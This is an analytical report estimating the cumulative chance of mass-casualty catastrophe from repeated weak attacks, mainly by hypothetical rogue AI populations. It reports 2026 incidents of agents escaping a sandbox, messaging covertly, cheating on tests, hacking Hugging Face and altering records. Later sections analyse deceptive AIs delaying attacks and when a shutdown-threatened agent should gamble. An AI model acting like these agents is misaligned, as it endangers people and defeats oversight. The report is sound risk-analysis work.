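# The cumulative probability of catastrophe from repeated low-success attacks by persistent agents

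## What is being estimated, and for whom

The cumulative probability of catastrophe from repeated attacks is the chance that at least one of many attempts to cause mass deaths succeeds within a stated period. Even if each attempt will almost certainly fail, at least one success can be likely if attackers try often enough. Risk analysts reason the same way about floods and machine failures, where an event with a small chance in any one year becomes likely over enough years.

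Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts over ten years, each with a 0.5% chance of success on average. Any single attempt is very likely to fail. But if the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is only about 61% (0.995^100), so the chance of at least one success is about 39%. This is the report's running example. Its figures are hypothetical and were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

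The attackers could be people, but the argument applies most strongly to a rogue AI population, which may not exist yet. A rogue AI population consists of many running copies of AI agents that no person or organisation controls. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no supervision.

### The terms

An *attempt* is any effort to cause a mass-casualty event that gets past planning, even if it fails or somebody stops it halfway. The line at planning is partly arbitrary, but an analyst has to draw it somewhere and use it consistently. If only one plan in ten becomes an attempt, someone who counted plans in the running example would have 1,000 of them, each with a 0.05% chance of success, and would get the same cumulative probability of 39%. The estimate goes wrong when the count uses one definition and the chance uses the other. Giving each of the 1,000 plans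 the 0.5% chance that applies to an attempt would raise the cumulative probability above 99%, solely because the definitions don't match.

The *per-attempt chance*, or p, is the probability that a single attempt causes a catastrophe. It already accounts for possible intervention by police or guards, so an analyst who multiplies it by the chance of evading detection counts the same obstacle twice. The 0.5% is an average, and individual attempts may have very different chances of causing a catastrophe. The value of p can also change. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is discussing AI risk as a whole, but the point also applies to p, because better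 defences lower it and more capable attackers raise it.

A *catastrophe* is an event that kills more than a stated number of people. The analyst must fix that number before making the estimate, because p is very different for a threshold of a thousand deaths than for one of a million, and an analyst who can change the threshold afterwards can get almost any answer. The running example works for either threshold, as long as the 0.5% refers to the same one throughout.

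The *cumulative probability* is then the probability that at least one attempt succeeds within a stated period. The period matters as much as the threshold, and a figure without a period means very little. At ten attempts a year, the attackers in the running example have about a 5% chance of success in the first year and 39% over the decade.

Last, a *persistent agent* is an attacker, human or AI, that can try again after a failure. A group can be persistent even if its members are not. For example, an organisation might send another person after the first dies in an attack. With AI agents, it makes sense to treat the whole population as the attacker, because losing one copy changes little.

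### Why AI agents seem to fit, and why weak ones matter

The argument fits human attackers badly, because it is hard to picture the same people making a hundred serious attempts. Someone who has failed may be in prison or dead, and a group that has failed tends to lose money, members and nerve.

AI agents look different from human attackers. Once a model is trained, running another copy takes only computing time, and copies do not tire or grow discouraged as people do. Arresting a human attacker also removes everything that person had learned, whereas shutting down one copy leaves the others running with the same abilities. Agents can also pass on what they find, so a later attempt may start where an earlier one stopped. But copies of one model that share their notes may also share their mistakes, and a hundred attempts with the same flaw are much less likely to produce a success than a hundred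 independent ones.

Running copies of an AI agent is cheap but not free. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) reports a comparison with botnets, networks of hijacked devices under an attacker's control, by Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Lee said that a traditional botnet costs its operator little to keep going, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Companies that sell access to their models can watch for abuse and cut off access. Openly available models remove that control, but somebody still has to pay for the machines.

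The leash is a reason to focus on agents without frontier computing power, meaning the large data centres where the leading companies train and run their strongest models. A rogue population would have trouble getting access to such a data centre and more trouble keeping it, since the owner would probably notice. It would more likely run weaker models on whatever hardware it could rent or steal. Defenders would have better models, so each attempt would probably fail. Any large risk from such a population would therefore have to come from the number of attempts and the time available for them. Agents with frontier computing power would pose a different problem, because one or a few attempts might be enough.

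What counts as "weak" here changes over time, because a population that trails the frontier by a fixed distance still becomes more capable every year. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from outside the company, including open-source ones, will soon match those that carried out a serious intrusion in the summer of 2026.

Some security professionals already apply a version of the argument to cyberattacks. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making adequate decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption. A thousand small break-ins do a thousand times the damage of one, but a catastrophe as defined above does not build up that way. If 99 attempts kill nobody, they contribute nothing to the hundredth unless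 the attackers learn from them. Nelson's remark supports the idea that large numbers can make up for mediocre agents, but it does not help estimate p.

### What had happened by late 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI left a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. An internal research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the damage. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour independently.

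Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, which caused no catastrophic harm.

The agents' persistence and their sharing of information both matter to the argument about repeated attempts. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack came from those 198. Early in July, OpenAI's security staff, who did not yet understand what was happening, wiped the agents' shared message board during a repair, and the agents had a new one within days. Sharing also brought quick results. Greenblatt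 (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test within four hours.

This is good evidence that present agents can be persistent in the required sense. It is weaker evidence about how they would behave in an attack on people, because failing a test has no consequences for an agent. The evidence does not settle whether agents would attempt an attack that is unlikely to succeed when failure would expose them.

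Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes two other cases that came to light that summer. OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to trade answers to their tasks, and an agent in tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute had directed harmful activity at real people outside the test. When someone challenged that agent in public, it altered the record of what it had done and considered carrying on under a new identity.

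Amodei (2026) drew the most alarming conclusion from these events. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow down and described the fear that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in July could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". It put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars but gave no number of deaths, so it cannot supply a per-attempt chance. A botnet of that kind would, however, give a rogue population computers to run on.

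Many specialists did not accept the forecast, or the description of events behind it. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that "the security of those sandboxes was extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, saw the Hugging Face attack as a result of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports both views. On this reading, people set the agents' goals and failed to block the means the agents used to pursue them.

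The sceptics seem to be largely right about motive. OpenAI traces the attack to cheating on assigned tasks, and nothing in its account suggests that any agent aimed to hurt anyone. But this does not change the evidence on persistence. An agent that keeps trying because training rewarded it for trying makes as many attempts as one with a purpose of its own.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, which means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, from breaking out, which means leaving the confines that a developer has set. The July agents did both, but they did not fully escape, which would have meant keeping themselves running beyond their developer's reach. In October 2026, Sourbut judged full escape still "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". OpenAI could stop the test runs and lock away the model's weights (the numbers that make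 up a trained model) because it controlled both. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, said in an Associated Press story republished by ABC News that escaped agents would run on hardware that they or an unwitting customer paid for, and that nobody would be in a position to unplug them.

No self-sustaining rogue population was publicly known by late 2026. At the end of October, *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still described self-replicating AI as something Anthropic expected soon. The lack of a known case is some evidence that no such population exists, but it would be stronger evidence if detection were quick. One team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' unauthorised messages in late May, but the people running the security response in early July did not know this. OpenAI also kept quiet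 about the wiki for months. If a company can miss or withhold what its own agents do on its own machines, a small population on rented hardware could go unnoticed for some time.

### The conditions

The 39% in the running example therefore answers a hypothetical question. It is the chance of a catastrophe given that a rogue population exists, that it survives through the ten years, and that it wants to cause mass death. "Wants" is shorthand. It implies no inner life, only that the agents' behaviour steers towards mass death, whether as a goal left over from some earlier instruction or as a means to something else. Each condition has a probability of its own, and the result must be multiplied by all of them:

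P(catastrophe) = P(exists) × P(survives, if it exists) × P(wants mass death, if it exists and survives) × P(at least one success, if all three hold)

If the probabilities are 50% for existence, 50% for survival and 10% for motive, the chance that all three conditions hold is 2.5%, and the 39% falls to about 1%. A more worried analyst might use 90%, 90% and 50%, and would get 16%. One who used 10%, 20% and 1% would get roughly 1 in 13,000. None of these inputs is based on measurement, but they show how widely analysts who accept the same p and the same number of attempts can differ on the final figure because they disagree about the conditions.

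The incidents of 2026 are least informative about motive. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that they foreshadow AI seizing power by military force, but sees large-scale threats from poorly controlled AI that fall well short of a takeover. A mass-casualty attack could be one such threat, since it requires no ability to govern afterwards. However, something would have to give the agents the aim of killing people, and no agent in the cases above had that aim.

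Populations can survive for different lengths of time, which affects how many attempts they make. A population that lasts four years at ten attempts a year makes 40 attempts, and its cumulative probability of catastrophe is about 18%. An analyst can account for early shutdown by lowering the probability of survival or by reducing the number of attempts, but doing both would count it twice.

Each factor contains an "if" because the conditions affect one another. A population of agents that tries to kill people will provoke a much harsher response than one that quietly earns money to pay for its servers, so the survival rate of rogue agents in general would overestimate the survival rate of the dangerous ones.

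The probability of catastrophe from this source also cannot exceed the probability that the conditions hold. All 100 attempts depend on the same population existing and having the same aim, so if it does not exist or has no such aim, none of the attempts occurs. If the probability that the conditions hold is 2.5%, even ten thousand attempts would leave the probability of catastrophe from this source at no more than 2.5%.

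## The first calculation: independent attempts with a constant chance

If all three conditions hold, the remaining factor is the probability of at least one success. The simplest calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probability that another succeeds, and that p is the same for every attempt. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents, but the result is the baseline that any more realistic estimate has to adjust.

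### From one attempt to many

The easiest way to find the probability of at least one success is to calculate the probability that every attempt fails and subtract it from 1. Only one possible history consists entirely of failures, while a huge number include at least one success, such as a success on the first attempt, on the 40th, or on both the third and the 71st.

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

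P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the running example, (1 − p)^n is 60.6%, which leaves 39.4%.

This multiplication assumes that the attempts are independent. The second number in the product should be the chance that the second attempt fails *given that the first one did*. If the attempts are independent, that chance is still 99.5%, and so is the chance for each of the remaining 98. If one failure makes the next more likely, the true product is larger than 60.6% and the cumulative probability is below 39.4%.

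Multiplying n by p gives the expected number of successes, which is the average over many imagined repetitions of the same ten years. Here that average is 0.5, but the probability of at least one success is 39.4%, not 50%. The two differ because a decade with two or more successes adds each of them to the average but counts only once toward the probability. The 39.4% is made up of a 30.4% chance of exactly one success and a 9.0% chance of two or more.

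When n × p is small, the shortcut is nearly exact because more than one success is very unlikely. It overestimates the probability by roughly half the square of n × p, which is about a tenth of a percentage point for ten attempts with a 0.5% chance each. n × p is always an upper limit, even if the attempts are not independent. The limit is useless once n × p, the expected number of successes, exceeds 1, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

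| Attempts (p = 0.5%) | Expected successes (n × p) | Cumulative probability | Added by one further attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.48 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39.4% | 0.30 percentage points |
| 500 | 2.5 | 91.8% | 0.04 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.003 percentage points |

The last column shows why the curve levels off. Another attempt can raise the cumulative probability only in histories where every earlier attempt has failed. These make up 61% of histories after 100 attempts, but only 8% after 500.

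Because the cumulative probability levels off, defenders who cut the number of attempts from 1,000 to 500 still face a 92% chance of catastrophe. To bring it below 10% at this value of p, they would have to limit the attackers to 21 attempts. The chance of a catastrophe passes 50% at 139 attempts and reaches 95% at about 600. For any small p, these two thresholds are about 0.7/p and 3/p attempts.

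When p is small, the cumulative probability therefore depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. Agents that are a hundred times less likely to succeed on each attempt, with a 0.005% chance, reach the same 39%, but only if they can make 10,000 attempts.

Differences in p between attempts usually have little effect on the cumulative probability, as long as the average stays at 0.5%. If 50 of the attempts had a 1% chance and the other 50 had none, the cumulative probability would be 39.5%. Only an extreme case would change it much. For example, one attempt with a 50% chance and 99 with none would give 50%. Uncertainty about the average is more serious, because an error in p affects all 100 attempts.

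### Attempts at a steady rate

Nobody will know in advance that there will be exactly 100 attempts. An analyst is more likely to have an average rate, such as ten a year, and the actual number might be six in one year and 14 in another. The usual model for this is a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a constant average rate and the number in one period is independent of the number in the next. Virtamo shows in the lecture notes *Poisson process* that if events arrive at a rate of λ per year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

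The analyst needs the chance of no successes, but that formula would give the chance of no attempts. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains how to go from attempts to successes. In a stretch of time δ so short that two attempts are practically impossible, the chance of one attempt is λ × δ, and the chance of a successful attempt is λ × δ × p. Successes therefore form their own Poisson process with rate λ × p.

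The textbook chapter *Merging and Splitting Poisson Processes* reaches the same result by adding up cases, using restaurant customers who each buy a drink with probability p. With attempts in place of customers, and μ for the average number of attempts in the period, the probability that there are k attempts is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!, and the probability that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible k gives e^(−μ) × e^(μ(1 − p)), which simplifies to e^(−μp). Since μ is the rate times the number of years,

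P(at least one success) = 1 − exp(−rate × p × years)

In the running example the exponent is 10 × 0.005 × 10, or 0.5, so the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 39.3%. The fixed count of 100 attempts gave 39.4%, so uncertainty about the exact number of attempts makes almost no difference as long as the average rate is right. For the same population, the formula gives a 22% chance within five years and a 63% chance within twenty.

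The attempt rates of separate groups add up if the groups act independently. Three rogue populations that make two, three and five attempts a year pose the same risk as one that makes ten, if p is the same for all of them.

The MIT lecture states that the derivation requires each arrival's success to be independent of the other outcomes and of the timing of the arrivals. The second requirement is easy to overlook. An attempt that a population has spent three years preparing is probably more likely to succeed than one made by a population that makes an attempt every month. If so, an analyst can't vary the rate and p independently.

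A constant rate and a constant p also imply that past failures don't affect the chance of a later catastrophe. If ten years pass without one, the chance for the next ten is still 39%. A hundred failures in a row should reassure people somewhat, but only because nobody knows p for certain, and a long run of failures is evidence that it is lower than the analyst thought. If p were known to be 0.5%, the failures would give no reason to change the 39% estimate.

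### Cooper and Sotos

The most developed use of this arithmetic comes from a debate about extraterrestrial life. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the galaxy seems to offer plenty of opportunity for intelligent life yet shows no sign of it. The mathematician Joshua Cooper (2013) proposes an answer in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*. He argues that any species advanced enough for space travel will soon master its own biology, and then some individual will use that knowledge to destroy the species.

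In Cooper's model, each attack kills about half the population, so the first does not wipe out a species. Reducing eight billion people to fewer than one would take about 33 halvings. Even if the survivors kept up the original rate of attacks, the average wait for the 33rd would be 33 times as long as for the first. If catastrophe is instead defined by a number of deaths, only the wait for the first attack matters, because that attack would exceed any threshold an analyst is likely to choose.

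John Sotos, a physician, generalised Cooper's model and reduced it to two numbers in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). E is the number of entities able to end civilisation, and P is the probability that a given one of them does so in a given year. The probability that none of them ends civilisation is (1 − P)^E over one year and (1 − P)^(E × y) over y years. This is the same formula as for independent attempts, with one attempt for each entity in each year. For small P it is very close to exp(−E × P × y).

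The median survival time is the number of years after which that probability has fallen to one half. Since exp(−0.693) is one half,

median survival time ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

The average survival time is somewhat longer, 1/(E × P), because a few lucky civilisations last a great while and pull the average up.

Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical research papers, to estimate E, taking about 180,000 authors as a proxy for the people with the relevant skills. The median survival time is then about 39 years if P is one in ten million, and about 390 years if P is one in a hundred million. At the first value of P, someone among the 180,000 uses the ability once every 56 years on average, and at the second, once every 560 years, so neither value is obviously pessimistic about human nature.

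The proxy is much the weaker part of this estimate. A publication record shows that someone has worked in a field, but not that they could end civilisation. The proxy also misses capable people who do not publish. Because E and P enter only as a product, a tenfold overestimate of either one makes the survival time ten times too short. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not settle whether the figures are too high. With 180,000 capable people and a P of one in ten million, civilisation would have an 84% chance of surviving any given decade, so a decade without disaster is likely even if the figures are right.

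In this model, half of all civilisations survive one median survival time, a quarter survive two, and only about one in 10^24 survives 80. Sotos considers this rate of loss high enough to explain why we see no other civilisations (the Fermi paradox), if every civilisation develops advanced biotechnology before it spreads to other stars.

In Sotos's model, the entities counted by E could include machine intelligences as well as people, so the model is relevant to rogue AI. But it is unclear how many entities a rogue population would be. A thousand running copies could count as a thousand entities, or as a single entity with a P a thousand times as high. E × P is the same either way, and so is the survival time. This equivalence fails if the copies share flaws, because they are then not independent.

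### Why Sotos's P is not the per-attempt chance

Sotos's P is different from the p used here. P is the chance that an entity able to end civilisation does so within a year, so it combines willingness and opportunity. The lowercase p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. In Sotos's model that chance is 100%, because the weapon never fails.

A thought experiment in *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) isolates the willingness component of P. Torres supposes that every person on Earth has a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. To end humanity on purpose, a person would have to accept their own death and want everyone else dead. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it. Torres judges a world with one such weapon and a warlike population to be more dangerous than a world with many such weapons and a peaceful population. In Sotos's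 terms, the peaceful world has a high E and a tiny P.

Torres's test is too strict for a mass-casualty attack, because an attacker who wants to kill a hundred thousand people need not want to die or to kill everyone. More agents would therefore qualify, so P for a catastrophe of that size should be higher than P for the end of civilisation. Torres also thinks that far more agents could cause a disaster by mistake than would cause one deliberately. Accidents are not attempts as defined here, so an analyst who borrows a value of P should check whether it includes them.

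We can translate between the two models by splitting Sotos's P into the number of attempts each entity makes per year and the chance that an attempt works. In the running example, ten attempts a year at 0.5% each produce an average of 0.05 successes a year, so the median time to a catastrophe is about 14 years. A Sotos model with 1,000 entities and a P of one in 20,000 gives the same result.

Confusing the two quantities can produce large errors. Suppose that each of the 180,000 people in Sotos's proxy has a one-in-ten-million chance of attempting an attack each year, but that only 0.5% of attempts work. The median survival time is then nearly 8,000 years instead of 39. Assuming that the weapon always works therefore shortens the median by a factor of 200, which is more than any plausible dispute about the number of authors in PubMed could change it.

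### What the model holds fixed

Sotos's basic formula assumes an infallible weapon, independence, and constant values of E and P, though Sotos acknowledges that P may vary. The formula also leaves out any response to near misses, because if the first use of the weapon ends civilisation, nobody is left to learn from it. When attempts can fail, as nearly all of them do in the running example, defenders can detect the failures and attackers can study them. A model of weak, persistent agents therefore needs to allow for both, since either could change p from one attempt to the next.

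The assumption that E is constant has attracted the most direct criticism. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe in the World with Exponentially Growing Technologies*, derive the same formula but call the assumption of a stable number of agents "unfounded". They argue that as technology gets cheaper, more groups can afford the dangerous kinds. In their example with a constant number of agents, 100 groups each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe per year, and the cumulative probability takes about 100 years to reach 10% and about 3,000 years to reach 95%. They consider such slow growth in risk unrealistic because the number of groups would not stay at 100 that long.

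The criticism applies to the basic formula but less to Sotos, who also calculated what happens when E grows. With growth of 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years shrinks to about 190, by which time there are between six and seven times as many capable entities as at the start. The longer the median survival time under the constant model, the more growth shortens it. A median of 39 years would fall only to about 33 at the same growth rate, because growth has little time to build up.

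Shovelain and Turchin assume much faster growth, with the number of agents doubling every two years, and conclude that the risk goes from negligible to overwhelming within about a decade. Their calculation overstates how fast the risk rises. It treats the latest number of agents as if they had all been present from the beginning, and its growth rate doubles the number every 1.4 years instead of every two. Starting from one agent with an annual chance of one in 100,000, they get a cumulative probability of 98.7% after 20 years. Adding up the risk year by year, with the number of agents doubling every two years, gives about 3%.

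Their main point still holds after the correction. The cumulative probability still reaches 95% after about 33 years, whereas a single agent with the same annual chance would need 300,000 years. The paper is an unfinished draft that still contains the writers' questions to each other about the equations. When Shovelain and Turchin posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, Turchin said that work on it had stopped in 2018, but that the idea of accumulated risk growing faster than exponentially still held. Whether it holds for rogue AI depends on how quickly a population of rogue AIs could add copies and how many of those copies would make attempts.

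## Estimating how many attempts there would be

An error in the number of attempts, n, matters as much as an error in p. There is no record of rogue AI attacks to count from, so analysts have to estimate n from its components and then compare the result with what human attackers have done.

### What counts as one attempt

A thousand copies of an agent working on one plan make one attempt, because the plan succeeds or fails as a whole. The extra copies may improve its chance of success, and that effect is counted in p. Agents that drop a plan before acting on it have made no attempt, however much work they put into it. An attempt continues when agents find a way around an obstacle, but a new one begins if they lose their progress and have to start again.

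Even with these rules, n can easily shift tenfold. Suppose the 100 attempts in the running example come in series of ten, with each series run by one group using the same approach. Someone who counts series gets an n of 10. Each series has a 4.9% chance of producing a catastrophe, so the cumulative probability is still 39%. But if that person applies the 0.5% probability for a single attempt to each series, the calculated cumulative probability drops to 4.9%.

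The number of attempts depends just as much on how much effort distinguishes an attempt from planning. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, counts a person as trying to make a biological weapon after at least one month of effort. Using terrorist case studies and a survey of forecasters, Righetti estimates that about 32% of those people would still be trying after three months, 16% after six and 8% after a year. A one-year threshold would therefore give about a twelfth as many attempts as a one-month threshold, but those attempts would be more serious, so their average p would be higher.

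Published counts of past incidents differ for the same reason. Binder's *Pick Your POICN* introduces a database of 517 events related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism from 1990 to 2017, or about 18 a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, or about one of each a year. Other estimates it mentions range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year, although they are meant to measure the same thing. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019.

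Few of these events would qualify as attempts at a catastrophe. Many were hoaxes, threats or attacks on a handful of people, so using any of these totals as n would count lesser events as attempts at a catastrophe. Abandoned plans are still worth recording separately. The Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do.

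### Groups, attempts and years

The count has three parts:

n = active groups × attempts per group per year × years each group survives

An active group is a set of agents that can mount an attempt with its own plan and resources. Five groups that each make two attempts a year and survive for ten years produce the 100 attempts of the running example. The number of running copies does not appear in the formula, because 50,000 copies could be one group or a hundred, depending on how they organise themselves.

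Survival is the only part of the estimate that human data help much with. Righetti cites research by Smith and colleagues, which found that lone terrorists lasted an average of 1,900 days, or about five years, between their first preparatory act and their arrest, while terrorist groups lasted 370 days. If each of the five AI groups faced a constant risk of shutdown and had the same average survival time as lone terrorists, it would be active for about 4.4 of the ten years. That would reduce n from 100 to 44 and give a cumulative probability of 20%. With the average for terrorist groups, n would be about 10 and the cumulative probability would be 5%. Both probabilities assume that no new groups replace those that authorities shut down.

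These figures are only a rough guide, even for people. Righetti notes that nobody knows how much illegal activity the lone terrorists carried out during those five years, so some may have lasted that long because they did very little.

### Why people have tried so rarely

The human record is most useful for estimating the rate of attempts, because far more people could carry out a biological attack than have tried. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide have the skill, money and practical ability to engineer a dangerous virus, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. The estimated share who would try each year is about 0.3 per million among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 0.03 per million among science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million among others.

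Multiplying those rates by the number of people in each group who could complete an attack gives roughly one attempt per century. Multiplying them by everyone in the three groups gives about 2.6 attempts a year, some 300 times as many. Both figures are consistent with Righetti's overall estimate of a 0.15% annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, but they imply different chances that a given attempt causes such an epidemic, about 20% if only able people are counted and about 0.06% if everyone is.

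Righetti rates the evidence on willingness as weak, and experts disagree about both willingness and ability. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two specialists' estimates of how many Americans could misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone, while Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice.

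Montague's figure would largely explain why attacks are rare. If the higher figures are right, most people able to attack must have no wish to, and there is some support for that. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, while one expert it interviewed counted fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that most people are busy and "don't want to do terrorism."

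Olvera adds that even people who want to kill have reason not to use a disease. They cannot aim or time it, and it may spread to their own side. For almost any practical purpose, a bomb, gun or cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. Only one bioterrorist attack since the 1980s has killed anyone.

An attacker who wants as many deaths as possible would mind the lack of control less, so the number of such people matters a great deal. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) revisits the question behind the doomsday-button thought experiment and distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous agents have only one of these as their ultimate goal. The typology widens the pool of possible attackers beyond those who would press the button, but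 it gives no estimate of the pool's size.

The pool of potential attackers seems small but not empty. SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, summarizing Torres's talk at a 2023 conference, says that most people cannot imagine deliberately exterminating humanity, but "a few can – and do". However, *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) describes a literature search by Kallenborn and Ackerman that found no group with both the will and the capability to destroy the world. Even the cult Aum Shinrikyo, a standard example of such a group, may not qualify, since members told an interviewer that they expected to survive the apocalypse and rebuild afterwards.

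These reasons carry over to AI agents only in part. An AI agent cannot catch a disease and has no family to protect. But a rogue population on rented machines needs people to run power stations and data centres, so a large enough catastrophe could shut down its hardware. An agent that aims to keep running would therefore have a strong reason not to attack, unlike one that pursues mass death for its own sake. The human willingness rates are not evidence of how common agents that pursue mass death would be.

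### Acting early or waiting

In the running example, agents attack repeatedly, each time with a one in 200 chance of success. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether agents would do that.

Those who expect early failures point out that agents will misjudge their own chances. The first attack will then come from the most overconfident agent, so the typical agent's judgement makes little difference. Suppose an attack needs ten years of preparation, and 100 agents' estimates of that time average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The lowest estimate will typically be about five years, so the first agent attacks after half the preparation it needs. With only three agents, the lowest estimate is typically above eight years. The agents with the worst judgement can also start earlier, because weak models exist before strong ones.

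This argument assumes that the agents' errors differ. If all 100 agents are copies of one model with the same information, they may all reach nearly the same estimate, leaving no overconfident outlier to act first.

In the post *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expects advanced AI systems to resemble one another closely. In the discussion of the post, he argues that deceptive AIs with the same goals could coordinate, wait for the best moment and then all act at once. Another participant restated the argument this way. If AIs can deceive people and know whether a takeover would work before they are able to take over the world, they will hold back until they are likely to win, and the first attempt will probably succeed.

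A critic in the same discussion replied that a deceptive system need not be good at hiding its deception. Hubinger answered that developers should find the clumsy ones in training and not release them. That answer is weaker for a rogue population, because its members may have left a developer's control before anyone finished checking them, or may run on openly available models that somebody has altered. The participants were also discussing attempts to take over the world, which require much more than a mass-casualty attack. An agent could be wise enough to put off a takeover attempt and still misjudge a mass-casualty attack.

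The two views lead to different values of n and p. If agents act too early, there will be many attempts with a small p, as in the running example. If they wait, there might be two attempts with a 22% chance each, which gives the same cumulative probability of 39%. Acting early would almost certainly produce dozens of failures for people to notice, but if agents wait, the first visible attempt might be the catastrophe. The lack of known attempts so far would therefore be much more reassuring about impatient agents than about patient ones.

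A population could also contain both rash and patient attempts. Sixty rash attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, have a cumulative probability of about 6%. Adding a single patient attempt with a 30% chance raises it to 34%. Most of the risk then comes from the patient attempt, which an analyst who estimated p from the failures would miss.

### When a long shot makes sense

An agent may attack at low odds even if it judges its chances correctly. For example, an agent that cares only about succeeding eventually might have a choice between attacking now with a 0.5% chance of success and preparing for some years to attack with a 20% chance. If a failed attack would end its existence, it does better to attack now only if its chance of surviving until the later attack is below 2.5%, since 2.5% of 20% is 0.5%.

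An agent that expects to be shut down or replaced could easily be below that line. Hubinger describes an AI that is unsure of its strength but may feel "forced to" act because another AI might move first, or because developers might replace it with a system that has different values. He thinks similarity between AIs weakens this pressure, since a successor with the same goals would continue to pursue them. His critic saw no reason to expect AIs with unintended goals to all share the same ones.

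Failure might also do the agent very little harm. If the agent is certain to survive until the later date, and a failed attack now only reduces its chance of being able to attack then, attacking now is worthwhile only if the reduction is less than about 2%. A hundred attempts with a 0.5% chance of success each are therefore a sensible strategy only if failures go almost unnoticed or the attackers have almost no chance of surviving to attack later.

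All of this assumes that waiting improves the odds. A population without frontier computing power may expect its odds to get worse, because defenders with stronger models could improve faster than it does. If its chance of success would fall from 0.5% to 0.3% over the next few years, it gains nothing by waiting. Weak agents therefore have more reason than strong ones to act early, which makes many attempts with a small p more plausible for the population considered here than for AI in general.

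### What limits the number for AI agents

A rogue population could write thousands of plans a year. To turn a plan into an attempt, it needs money, physical work, usually some human help, and a way to stay hidden. The scarcest of these limits the number of attempts. If a population has enough money for 50 attempts a year and enough helpers for 10, but can conceal only 4, it makes 4. Doubling the number of copies would double the number of plans but would not change the other limits, unless the extra copies can earn money or recruit people.

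Even if an AI agent can copy itself, the need to recruit people still limits how many attacks it can attempt. Each helper has to be paid, persuaded or deceived, and each can make mistakes or go to the police. In the survival figures for terrorists, groups lasted about a fifth as long as people acting alone, which suggests how much this might matter, although other differences between groups and loners may explain part of the gap. An AI agent that depends on several people probably resembles a group more than a lone attacker, even if the agent does all the planning itself.

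Human helpers also get discouraged, unlike AI agents. If only 8% of people who put in a month of effort are still going after a year, an agent may have to replace its helpers several times during one long attempt. Each replacement takes time and adds another person who knows something about the attempt.

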